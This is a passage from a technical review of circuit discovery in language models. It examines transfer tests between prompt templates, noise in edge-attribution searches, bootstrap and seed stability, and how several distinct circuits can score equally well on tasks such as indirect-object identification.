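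These scores rose because their denominator, GPT-2 small's logit difference, fell on the altered prompts while the circuit's logit difference stayed high. Suppose the circuit's logit difference is 3.0 on both kinds of prompt, while the model's is 3.5 on ordinary prompts and 1.2 on altered ones. The score then rises from 86% to 250%. The extra mention evidently weakens the model's preference through edges outside the circuit, so the circuit omits edges that matter on these prompts.

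Rai and colleagues use a similar variant that mentions Mary a second time by adding that she was talking on the phone. GPT-2 small answered 68.4% of these prompts correctly, compared with about 99% of ordinary ABBA and BABA prompts.

### The transfer test

A fixed circuit's score on a new variant is hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. The transfer test provides one by repeating the search on the new variant. Write f(C, B) for the faithfulness of circuit C on the test prompts of variant B. The researcher finds one circuit on variant A and another of the same size on variant B, scores both on B, and subtracts:

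shortfall from A to B = f(circuit from B, B) − f(circuit from A, B)

Both scores use the same prompts and the same denominator, so a weak model effect on variant B doesn't by itself create a gap between them. The researcher then repeats the test in the other direction, because A's circuit may fail on B even if B's circuit works on A.

ABBA and BABA prompts are an example. Rai and colleagues searched GPT-2 small on each order by ablating every edge directly and keeping the top 5%:

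| Prompts used in the search | Score on ABBA | Score on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| BABA | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The ABBA circuit falls 40 points short on BABA prompts, but the BABA circuit does slightly better on ABBA prompts than the ABBA circuit itself, so transfer works in only one direction. With EAP-IG, the scores are lower but the pattern is similar. The ABBA circuit scores 0.52 on BABA prompts, compared with 0.85 for BABA's own circuit, and the BABA circuit scores 0.55 on ABBA prompts, compared with 0.59 for ABBA's own. A researcher who had searched only ABBA prompts would have had no reason to expect the failure on BABA prompts.

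### Transfer between 136 pairs of variants

Rai and colleagues ran this test on their 32 dataset variants, pairing only variants that differed in a single respect. In IOI, for example, they added a third person, changed the verb to the passive, or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". In entity binding, they varied the number of boxes from two to eight. In lists of eight, they also varied the position of the box that the prompt asks about.

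GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were each tested only on the tasks they could do, which left 136 pairs of variants. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall exceeded both variants' noise floors. A variant's noise floor is the difference that resampling the test prompts alone can produce.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
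| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions, but 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so these totals mostly reflect that task. In sequence completion, every pair transfers in both directions, even though the patterns vary in length.

The position of the queried box has one of the largest effects. On Qwen, the circuit from prompts about the first box scores 0.89 on prompts about the second box. Its score declines gradually to 0.68 for the seventh box, then drops sharply to 0.27 for the eighth. The circuit from prompts about the eighth box scores 0.93 on its own prompts and 1.22 on prompts about the first box. The main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full table gives 0.80.

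The seven pairs that fail both ways are the strongest evidence that a model handles two variants differently. Three of them, one for each model, compare names with letters in IOI. A fourth, on Llama, compares the three-person prompts with those where Mary is on the phone. The other three, two on Qwen and one on Llama, involve the last position in entity binding.

### Chance and the quality of the search

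Each pair gives two directed comparisons, so Rai and colleagues applied their rule 272 times. They found 100 failures, one from each of the 86 pairs that failed in one direction and two from each of the seven that failed in both. Some comparisons would fail by chance even if every circuit were as good as the target variant's own. A noise floor is the value that 5% of chance differences exceed, and half of those differences go in the direction that counts as a failure, so about 2.5% of the 272 comparisons, or 7, would be expected to fail by chance.

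The true number is probably lower, because both circuits run on the same prompts and the rule uses the larger of two floors. A pair is even less likely to fail in both directions by luck. If the directions were independent, the expected number of such pairs would be 0.1.

Luck in the choice of test prompts therefore explains few of the 100 failures, though it may explain some narrow ones. For example, on Llama, the circuit from three-person prompts falls 6.4 points short on the phone prompts, where the floor is 4.7. Each circuit and each test set also appears in several comparisons, so one unusually good or bad circuit can produce several failures.

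Luck in the circuit search is a more serious problem, because the noise floors don't include it. In five of the seven IOI variants on GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring circuit comes from another variant, which should seldom happen if each search reliably found the best circuit for its own variant. For example, the BABA circuit scores 0.89 on the phone prompts, where the phone circuit scores 0.56, and 0.85 on the passive prompts, where the passive circuit scores 0.52. Some transferred circuits may therefore score below the target variant's own circuit because their search went worse, rather than because the model does the task differently. Other transfers succeed only because the target variant's own circuit scores poorly.

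The obvious control is to repeat the search on a fresh sample of the same variant. If the repeat circuit scores 15 points below the original, a 15-point shortfall from another variant is little evidence of a difference between the variants. A weak search also explains the circuit in the last section that scored negatively on three-person IOI prompts. That circuit was found with EAP, the simpler relative of EAP-IG, and Rai and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from circuits that explain so little of their own data.

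Another weakness is that the rule treats only low scores as failures. On Qwen, the circuit from eight-box lists scores 1.98 on two-box lists, where the two-box circuit scores 1.11. This counts as a successful transfer, although the circuit has nearly twice the model's effect. The rule makes the opposite error in one of the seven pairs that fail both ways. On prompts about the third box, the third position's circuit scores 1.08 and the eighth position's circuit scores 0.96. The second score is closer to 1, but the rule records a 12-point failure. Comparing the scores' distances from 1, |1 − f|, would correct both cases.

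Edge overlap does not resolve the uncertainty either. The median Jaccard index is 0.45 for pairs of circuits that transfer in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transfer in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both. Two circuits from separate halves of one variant's data reach only 0.58, so most of the difference in edges would appear even without changing the variant. The circuits for two and three operands have an index of only 0.36, yet both score 0.93 on one test set and 0.90 on the other. The circuits for the fourth and eighth positions in entity binding have a higher index, 0.48, but transfer in neither direction.

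### One circuit for two tasks

A search on pooled templates can return a circuit with a good score even if the templates use different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this by pooling prompts from two different tasks, addition and entity binding. On Llama, the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A search on 300 prompts from each task returned a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The single-task circuits, which were the same size, scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own tasks.

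This is possible because the mixed circuit is close to a selection of edges from the two separate circuits. Of its edges, 28% occur in both circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. The search ranks edges by their average importance over all the prompts. In an even mixture, an edge that only one task uses keeps about half of its original average, which is often enough to stay in the top 5%.

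The same thing happened in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG. No mixed circuit scored below 0.46 on either task. On GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, while a circuit from an even mixture scored 0.63 on both tasks. Ablating edges directly gave a similar result for this pair.

A mixture does not always preserve both tasks. With EAP, two of nine task pairs on the larger models departed from the pattern, and in one of them the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Performance also depends on the proportions of the mixture. In the GPT-2 mixtures, the circuit reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score once IOI made up 30% of the prompts, and matched it at 40%.

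A high score on pooled prompts is therefore weak evidence of how many mechanisms the circuit contains. This matters most for interpretation, because a researcher who tries to read the addition and entity-binding circuit as one algorithm will look for a connection between parts that never work together.

### Circuits that cluster by template

In transfer tests, the researcher has to choose the variants in advance. Finding a circuit for each prompt and grouping the circuits by similarity shows which differences between prompts affect the circuit.

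Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did this for IOI. Their method, ACC++, needs only one ordinary run of the model and no corrupted prompts. It starts from the heads that directly affect the answer and looks for what makes each one attend to a particular word. It splits the head's input into the contributions of earlier components, and splits each contribution into directions that the head's query and key weights can read. It removes the most influential pieces until the head's attention falls below a threshold, and the removed pieces become edges of the circuit. It then repeats this for the earlier heads. Two circuits share an edge only if it connects the same components and uses the same direction in both.

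They used 15 wordings in both name orders and kept the prompts the model answered correctly. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group, with no clear subdivision by wording. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. A template change that makes little difference in one model may therefore matter in another, so a test can't simply reuse templates from earlier work.

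The GPT-2 groups have many components in common, including head 9.9, which copies the right name to the output, but they differ in the input that directs this head. The summaries of the signals it receives at the end of the sentence have a negative cosine similarity, so they point in broadly opposite directions. Descriptions that a language model generated from examples of each signal suggest an explanation. In BABA prompts, the indirect object is the second name, and four heads mark it as the "second item in a parallel pair". In ABBA prompts, the indirect object comes first, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

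Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive. By their statistical criterion, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small have a description that fits better than chance. The difference in the signals doesn't depend on the descriptions. However, the analysis explains where heads attend and doesn't test whether an ABBA circuit reproduces the model's answers on BABA prompts. Rai and colleagues tested this with transfer scores and found a failure in only one direction.

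Wu and colleagues found an even sharper division in subject-verb agreement. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates, using the circuit size at which the average unfaithfulness fell below 0.2. The circuits fell into two groups according to template, with many edges shared within each group and almost none shared between them. Ranking all the model's edges by importance separated the prompts in the same way. The results also depended on the template in their other tests, which covered the IOI and greater-than tasks and Pythia-160M.

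The high overlap within groups shows that the search gives similar results on similar prompts, so noise in the search can't easily explain an overlap near zero. There is also some evidence that the difference affects behaviour. The circuit from "The senators like to watch television shows and", discussed earlier, reversed the model's preference on "The teachers the parent".

Wu and colleagues conclude from these results that it may be impossible to find a comprehensive circuit for a task, because nobody can list every template. They add that anyone who intervenes on a circuit to change a model's behaviour can't predict the effect on templates that weren't included in the search. The worry about prediction seems justified, but the conclusion about comprehensive circuits is less certain, because a few circuits could cover an unlimited number of templates. Their agreement templates fell into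 two groups, and describing both would cover all the templates they tested.

Wu and colleagues also investigated sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero. Models trained this way tend to have smaller circuits, so they might have to use a single circuit for every template. They found no strong evidence that sparse training adequately reduces the dependence on templates, so researchers still have to check these circuits on other wordings, even though smaller circuits are easier to read.

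### Different edges with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues against treating different edges as different mechanisms. The researchers kept the prompt layout fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt has five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words, and the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, and the researchers matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition samples words according to their natural frequency.

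They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and generated three separate datasets for each condition, which gave 75 circuits. They found the circuits with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. The three datasets per condition are the main strength of the design, because they make it possible to measure how much circuits differ when the condition stays the same.

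The circuits differ a great deal, even within the same word-frequency band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band have an average Jaccard index of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. Across the five models, the gap between these averages ranged from 0.013 to 0.032, and its 95% interval always excluded zero. Word frequency therefore affects which edges the search selects, but the effect is tiny compared with the variation between repeats.

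The circuits also worked nearly as well on other bands as on the one used for the search, where their accuracy was 2 to 3 percentage points higher on average. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models under resample ablation. It disappeared under zero ablation, but the larger models also lost almost all their accuracy, which left little to compare. Mean ablation preserved more accuracy and also showed no significant advantage.

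In the four larger models, the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Edges that occurred in only one condition achieved 0% accuracy on their own, and only 1–2% of them appeared in all three repeats. The researchers attribute this to the model having several interchangeable routes. ACDC has to keep one of them, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps.

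One of their tests is less informative than it seems. They added what they call band-specific edges to the core that all five conditions share, and the accuracy gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the added sets contained all of a circuit's remaining edges, including those that several bands share. The shared edges would raise accuracy on other bands even if the truly specific ones didn't. The simpler comparison of whole circuits, which lose only 2 to 3 points on other bands, doesn't have this problem.

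The averages also hide a large asymmetry. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits from the two rarer bands reach 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands reach only 71.7% on rare words. The researchers attribute this to circuit size, because ACDC kept 3.2% of the edges for the rarest band and 2.5% for the most common. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as one-way transfer. They held circuit size constant, so the size explanation doesn't apply to their results, but it shows that one-way transfer can occur without two mechanisms.

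The researchers also swapped activations between prompts. They inserted the running total from the last word of one prompt into the model's run on another and checked whether the answer followed the inserted activation. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the answer is largely determined. The result therefore shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence about how the model computes that answer.

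The researchers checked that their methods could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue word meant that the model should copy from the prompt, and another meant that it should ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLPs. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Same-rule circuits also transferred almost perfectly between repeats, while the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

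A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement also varied word frequency. Circuits had an advantage of 0.2 to 1.9 points on their own frequency band, but it was statistically significant in only one of the five models. The main study could miss advantages below about 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

This is good evidence that a search can return different edges for the same computation, but it doesn't show that a model computes the answer in the same way for different templates. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves every word's role and position unchanged. Moving from ABBA to BABA changes the position of the answer, and moving from the first box to the eighth changes which words the model has to skip, so it is more plausible that a model would compute the answer differently in these cases.

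### Telling the two readings apart

Comparing variation across templates with variation across repeated searches on one template helps show whether search noise explains the differences between circuits. It does if circuits from two templates overlap about as much as circuits from two samples of one template, which is roughly what happened with word frequency. In Wu and colleagues' agreement prompts, the overlap was high within groups and almost zero between them, which noise doesn't explain. Rai and colleagues' failures in both directions fall between these two cases, with a median index of 0.45, compared with 0.58 for separate halves of one dataset.

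Low overlap can't settle the question, because interchangeable routes also produce it. Scores from repeated searches are more informative. Suppose three circuits from template A score 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 on template B, while three circuits from B score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.93. The search on A then consistently misses something required for B. If the circuits from A instead scored 0.50, 0.80 and 0.92 on B, the one low score would prove little.

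A consistent shortfall might still come from a few missing edges in an otherwise shared mechanism. Removing edges from the full model tests this. If templates A and B rely on separate routes, removing the edges specific to A should reduce performance on A but not on B, and removing those specific to B should do the opposite. The two-rule models showed this pattern when the researchers removed attention heads or MLPs. If either removal reduces performance equally on both templates, the edges are probably not specific to one template. If performance falls on neither, the model may have other routes, and the researcher has to remove several sets of edges together before drawing a conclusion.

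Swapping activations can then show whether shared components have the same function. The experiment for head 9.9 would transfer the head's incoming signal from an ABBA prompt to a BABA prompt before the model's answer is determined. If the head still finds the indirect object, the signal has the same meaning in both orders. If Franco and colleagues' account is right, the transferred signal should misdirect the head. An edge-based circuit can't reveal this difference, because the same edge can carry different information on different prompts.

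Part of the disagreement is about what counts as one mechanism. The ABBA and BABA circuits both end with head 9.9 copying a name, but they use different signals to choose it. A researcher who only wants to predict which heads matter can treat the circuits as one mechanism, but explaining how the model identifies the name requires describing both signals.

So far, the evidence for a real difference in mechanism is strongest between the two groups of agreement templates and between names and letters in IOI. In both comparisons, the circuits fail to transfer in either direction on all three models. The 86 one-way transfers could result just as easily from one variant yielding a more complete circuit as from a second mechanism.

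### Pooling, separating or grouping prompts

A researcher with several templates can search for a circuit on all of them together, search on each one separately, or sort the prompts before searching. The choice depends mainly on how the researcher intends to use the circuit.

Pooling the templates makes sense if the aim is one circuit that works on all of them, for example to narrow down which components to study. The discovery set should give each template enough weight that its edges are kept after averaging. The score should then be broken down by template. Rai and colleagues' pooled IOI circuit on GPT-2 small scores 0.73 on the pooled test set, 0.76 on BABA prompts and only 0.40 on ABBA prompts. ABBA prompts must have had only about a tenth of the weight in the pooled score, either because there were few of them or because the model's effect on them was small. An equal average of the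 two template scores would be 0.58.

If the claim extends to templates outside the dataset, the researcher should keep some templates out of the search. With ten templates, searching on eight and testing on the other two shows more about generalisation than testing with new names in the same ten. Repeating this with different pairs held out shows whether the result depends on the held-out templates being easy.

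If the aim is to explain how the model does the task, a separate circuit search for each template is the better choice. With ten templates, the ten searches produce 100 scores, one for every circuit on every template. Each circuit's score on a template should be compared with the score of that template's own circuit. Repeating each search on fresh prompts shows how much of the variation comes from the search. The paired bootstrap gives an error bar for each difference.

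The test has to preserve only the edges in the circuit. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, which adds so many edges that almost any circuit will seem to transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that keeping these extra connections raised the accuracy of the universally shared core by 85 percentage points in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

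**Group the prompts first** if the data have no template labels, or if the labels may not match the distinctions the model makes. Rai and colleagues propose a method for this:

1. Calculate the importance of every edge separately for each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress these marks to 20 numbers per prompt with principal component analysis, and use k-means clustering to group similar prompts.
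4. Run the ordinary circuit search on each group.

The method separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants that fail to transfer in either direction, it put all the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits were less distinct. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, while random groups of prompts showed some division in two of the seven. For the other pairs of variants, the method did not consistently reveal more structure than a random split.

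Rai and colleagues also used information that a user with unlabelled data would lack. An automatic rule for choosing the number of groups produced too many when the prompts came from one task, so they set it to the known number of variants. Without that knowledge, a researcher can try several numbers and compare each result with random groups of the same sizes. The groups are worth keeping only if their circuits do better on held-out prompts from their own group than on those from other groups, and by a wider margin than circuits from the random groups do.

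## Repeating the circuit search with new samples, seeds and settings

Researchers can repeat the search on new prompts from the same source to see how much circuits vary even when the template stays the same, and with different settings to see how much the circuit depends on their own choices.

### The search as an estimate

Fast search methods such as EAP and EAP-IG score every edge on every prompt, average each edge's scores, and keep the edges with the largest averages. The score approximates the edge's exact effect, which is the change in the output measure when the researcher ablates that edge alone. Measuring exact effects takes a separate run for each edge on each prompt, so EAP estimates them from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v,

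score = (z′(u) − z(u)) · ∇L

where z(u) and z′(u) are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. The loss is the output measure with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that corrupting the edge should hurt performance. The gradient at the clean activation can be close to zero even when a larger change would matter. EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted activations.

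An edge's mean score over the discovery set is an estimate, and its standard error depends on the standard deviation of the scores across prompts. Méloux and colleagues found that this standard deviation was about half the mean for exact effects and often larger than the mean for EAP's estimates. EAP tends to give smaller means and standard deviations than the exact method, but it reduces the means by a larger proportion, so they are less precise relative to their size.

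Small errors in the averages can then change which edges pass the cut-off, producing a different circuit. Suppose a model has five edges, the discovery set has four prompts, and the search keeps the top three edges. The last column shows the averages for a bootstrap sample that contains prompt 1 twice and omits prompt 2.

| Edge | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average | Bootstrap average |
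|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.75 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The original circuit consists of edges A, B and C, while the bootstrap circuit consists of A, B and D. They share two of four edges, so their Jaccard index is 0.5. But if the edges' scores simply added up, the two circuits would account for 85% and 84% of the original total. Edges near the cut-off usually have almost the same importance, so swapping one for another changes the list of edges far more than the faithfulness score.

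Larger discovery sets reduce the problem slowly. Suppose two edges have true averages of 3.0 and 2.9, and their scores vary independently across 500 prompts. If each standard deviation is half the mean, as for exact effects, the weaker edge gets the higher average score in about 14% of samples. If each standard deviation equals the mean, this happens in 30% of samples, and reducing that to 5% takes nearly 5,000 prompts. A circuit with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges has about 1,600 edges, so many pairs can have averages this close.

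### Bootstrap samples, new datasets and paraphrases

Méloux and colleagues repeated the EAP-IG search on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement. In one experiment, they drew 100 bootstrap samples of a dataset and ran the search on each. In another, they generated new datasets for the same task, and in a third, they paraphrased the prompts.

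Their search started with the 30 highest-scoring edges and added more, up to 2,000, until the selection contained a path from the model's input to its output. They measured overlap by the average Jaccard index over all pairs of circuits, and performance by circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the model's.

| Prompts for each search | Overlap, as published | Overlap, same five combinations | Error, as published | Error, same five combinations |
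|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 | 44% | 38% |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 30% | 16% |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 15% | 15% |

The published averages cover different tasks. The averages for bootstrap samples and new datasets come from eight combinations of model and task, but the average for paraphrases comes from only five, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. Agreement circuits overlap more than most under bootstrap resampling and have very high errors on the Llama models. Leaving them out of all three conditions widens the gap in overlap between bootstrap samples and the other two conditions. It also removes most of the apparent advantage of paraphrases over new datasets in circuit error.

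Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is especially sensitive to bootstrap resampling and that the resulting circuits are also less faithful. That would be strange, because an edge's average score has nearly the same standard error whether the researcher redraws n prompts from a large dataset or generates n new ones, so the two procedures should give similar overlaps. The detailed results suggest another explanation. The first column below gives the error of one circuit found on the original dataset without resampling.

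| Task and model | Error, original dataset | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 11% | 11% | 3% | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama | 65% | 66% | 15% | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Llama (instruct) | 69% | 69% | 22% | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Greater-than, Llama | 23% | 21% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than, Llama (instruct) | 20% | 21% | 18% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
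| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 6% | 8% | 6% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement, Llama | 80% | 80% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Agreement, Llama (instruct) | 75% | 75% | 74% | 0.69 | 0.77 |

The bootstrap errors match those on the original dataset almost exactly, so resampling didn't make the circuits worse. The newly generated datasets gave much lower errors on IOI, probably because the original IOI and greater-than prompts came from a published dataset and the new ones from a generator. The change of source can't explain everything, because greater-than has similar errors in both conditions but much lower overlap under the bootstrap. Overlap would be higher on the generated datasets if they contained more prompts. The comparison doesn't isolate resampling, and the figure of 0.561 mostly describes how stable the search was on those particular datasets.

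Several of these circuits are also too poor for their stability to matter much. The search returns similar Llama agreement circuits each time, but they change the model's prediction on about three quarters of the prompts. GPT-2 small's agreement circuit has perfect overlap because it is a single edge. That edge must connect the input directly to the output, since the search requires a path between them.

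GPT-2 small has lower errors and more stable circuits than the Llama models, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that circuit discovery may be harder in larger models. But the search started with 30 edges in every model, which is a much smaller share of a Llama model's edges, and this could also explain the difference. Starting with the same share of edges in each model would separate the two explanations.

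### Why stable paraphrase circuits don't contradict template effects

The overlap of 0.80 under paraphrasing may be compatible with the subject-verb agreement results of Wu and colleagues, whose circuits shared almost no edges across two groups of templates. The paraphrase experiment did not include subject-verb agreement, and it found each circuit by averaging over a whole dataset, whereas Wu and colleagues searched on single prompts. Averages over two datasets with a similar mixture of wordings can agree closely even if the wordings within each dataset use different edges.

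In the five combinations available, rewording the prompts changed the circuits about as much as generating new ones did. This is some evidence that IOI and greater-than circuits are robust to mild rewording, but it doesn't show whether they are robust to larger changes, such as a different order of names.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the dataset fixed and tried seven combinations of settings. These covered four scoring formulas, two ways of combining an edge's scores (sum or median), and three kinds of replacement activation (corrupted, mean, or a separate mean for each word position). They compared each circuit with the median circuit, meaning the most central of the seven. On the instruction-trained Llama model, the lowest overlap with the median circuit was 0.071 for IOI, 0.086 for greater-than and 0.531 for agreement.

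The lowest figures partly reflect circuit size. The 0.071 comes from circuits with nine and six edges that share one edge. When two circuits have different sizes, the Jaccard index can't exceed the smaller size divided by the larger. In one IOI comparison on the base Llama model, the median circuit had seven edges and another had 448. Their index was 0.016, the maximum for those sizes, so the larger circuit contained all seven edges of the smaller one. Researchers who compare settings should therefore either fix the number of edges or also report the fraction of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one contains.

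Requiring a complete path may explain some of the jumps in circuit size. If a small change in the scores removes an edge from the only path, the search has to keep adding edges until another path appears.

Circuit error hardly changed when the number and choice of edges did. On the instruction-trained model, the five settings that used corrupted activations produced greater-than circuits with 10 to 23 edges. All five circuits had an error of 20%, although their overlap with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. On IOI, the corresponding five circuits had 3 to 12 edges, and all had an error of 69%. On the base model, a circuit with 7 edges and one with 117 both had an error of 64%.

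An error of 69% makes it doubtful that the different circuits do the task equally well. More likely, they are so small that the replacement activations largely determine the output. Two settings returned the same six IOI edges, but the error was 69% when corrupted activations replaced the rest of the model and 82% when position-specific means did. Scoring the empty circuit under each kind of ablation would show directly how much the edges contribute.

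### Four meanings of "seed"

A paper may report that a circuit is stable across three seeds without making clear what the seeds changed. A seed can control which prompts are drawn, the random noise used in the corruption, the starting point of a learned search, or the model's training run. Stability across one kind of seed implies little about stability across the others.

The choice of prompt sample has received the most attention. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, studied whether a model expects a person or an inanimate cause at the end of a sentence. Their clean prompts resemble "The victim was examined by the", and the corrupted versions replace "examined" with "blinded". They ran EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and repeated the search with seeds 0, 1 and 42, each of which selected a different discovery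 set. At every circuit size, the three circuits had the same faithfulness, and their Jaccard indices were between 0.8 and 1.0.

These runs test the effect of drawing different prompts. Punzo and colleagues describe them in an appendix as different initialisations, but EAP-IG has no random starting point to vary. The discovery sets probably overlapped little, since each contained 500 prompt pairs from a pool of more than 4,200, and two independent draws of that size would share only about 12% of their pairs.

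Other features of the study probably helped raise the overlap. All the prompts have the same template, and the discovery sets contain only pairs that the model handled correctly by a clear margin. Punzo and colleagues also merged the query, key and value connections between two components into one edge, so circuits that differ only in which of these inputs they use count as the same. The selected circuits were large, containing 7% to 13% of the merged edges in three models and 1.7% in the fourth. Overlap approaches 1 as a circuit grows to include the whole model, so the informative figure is the minimum of 0.8.

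Rai and colleagues found a lower index, 0.58, between circuits from separate halves of one dataset, and the word-frequency study found 0.385 between repeats in its largest model. A search can therefore be very stable or quite unstable under new prompts, depending on the data, the method and the definition of an edge.

Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, tested the draw of prompts for a different kind of circuit. They connect sparse-autoencoder features in different layers if the features tend to be active on the same prompts and point in similar directions. They keep the 30 connections that are most specific to a behaviour. From the connected features they calculate vectors, which they add to the model's activations to change what it writes. With two seeds on the model Gemma-2-2B, they obtained these results:

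| | Toxic text | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the connections | 0.765 | 0.579 |
| Cosine similarity of the vectors | 0.898 | 0.969 |
| Reduction in the behaviour | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. The connections change more than the behaviour because each vector is an average over many features, so replacing a few of them barely changes it. But two seeds give only one pair of circuits to compare, and the behaviour was less stable in another test. When Saadatinia and colleagues kept the sycophantic prompts but drew new contrasting prompts from the same source, the overlap with the original circuit was 0.20, and the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014. They didn't test whether their circuits reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated, so the results concern steering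 rather than faithfulness.

The circuit a search finds can also depend on how much noise is used to corrupt the prompt. A researcher can add this noise as random numbers in the vectors that represent the prompt's words, rather than replacing names or years. Méloux and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small on IOI and greater-than, with nine noise levels from 0.01 to 5. As the noise increased, the circuits generally became less alike and their errors rose. Above 0.5, the circuits became more alike again but performed badly. Relative variation peaked at about 0.2, while errors were still fairly low, so Méloux and colleagues suggest that level as a starting point for stress tests on this model. There is no reason to expect the same level to suit another model, whose word vectors may have a different scale. If a search replaces words in the prompt instead, the equivalent test is to repeat it with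 new replacements.

The starting point matters only for methods that learn which edges to keep. Edge Pruning and a related method, DiscoGP, give each edge an adjustable number and train these numbers until the selected edges do the task. DiscoGP also adds random noise during training, so two runs on identical data can end with different edges. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, showed that DiscoGP can find two nearly separate solutions for IOI. But they added a penalty that pushed the second run away from the first run's edges, so their experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary restart would find such a different solution.

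The seed studies above all searched models that were already trained, so none of them measures the effect of retraining the language model from another random start, which would change the network itself. Franco and colleagues found different groupings of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, but those models also differ in training data and design.

A proper test would train several copies of one model on the same data and search each copy for the circuit. The Jaccard index would be of little use because the heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so head 9.9 in one copy may have the same function as head 9.4 in another. The researcher would have to match heads by function, or compare the circuits' sizes, scores and the steps they carry out.

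### Different circuits with equal scores

Chen and colleagues argue against the assumption that a task has a unique or nearly unique circuit. Their search minimises a sum of penalties for failing the task, using many edges, and leaving the rest of the model able to do the task. To find a second circuit, they add

(1 / number of edges in the model) × Σ p(e)

where p(e) is the current probability of keeping edge e and the sum covers the edges of the first circuit. They set every edge outside a circuit to zero and measure accuracy, which is how often the right name receives a higher probability than the other one.

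| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.041. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, with an index of 0.019. Chen and colleagues also report 20 good circuits for IOI, whose common core shrank as they added more, and one circuit with only three edges. Removing any one of those three edges from the model still leaves other good circuits. They conclude that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways of doing the task and should not be called *the* mechanism.

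However, two circuits can have the same accuracy but very different faithfulness scores. For example, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.1 on every prompt has an accuracy of 100%, and so does one with a logit difference of 5.

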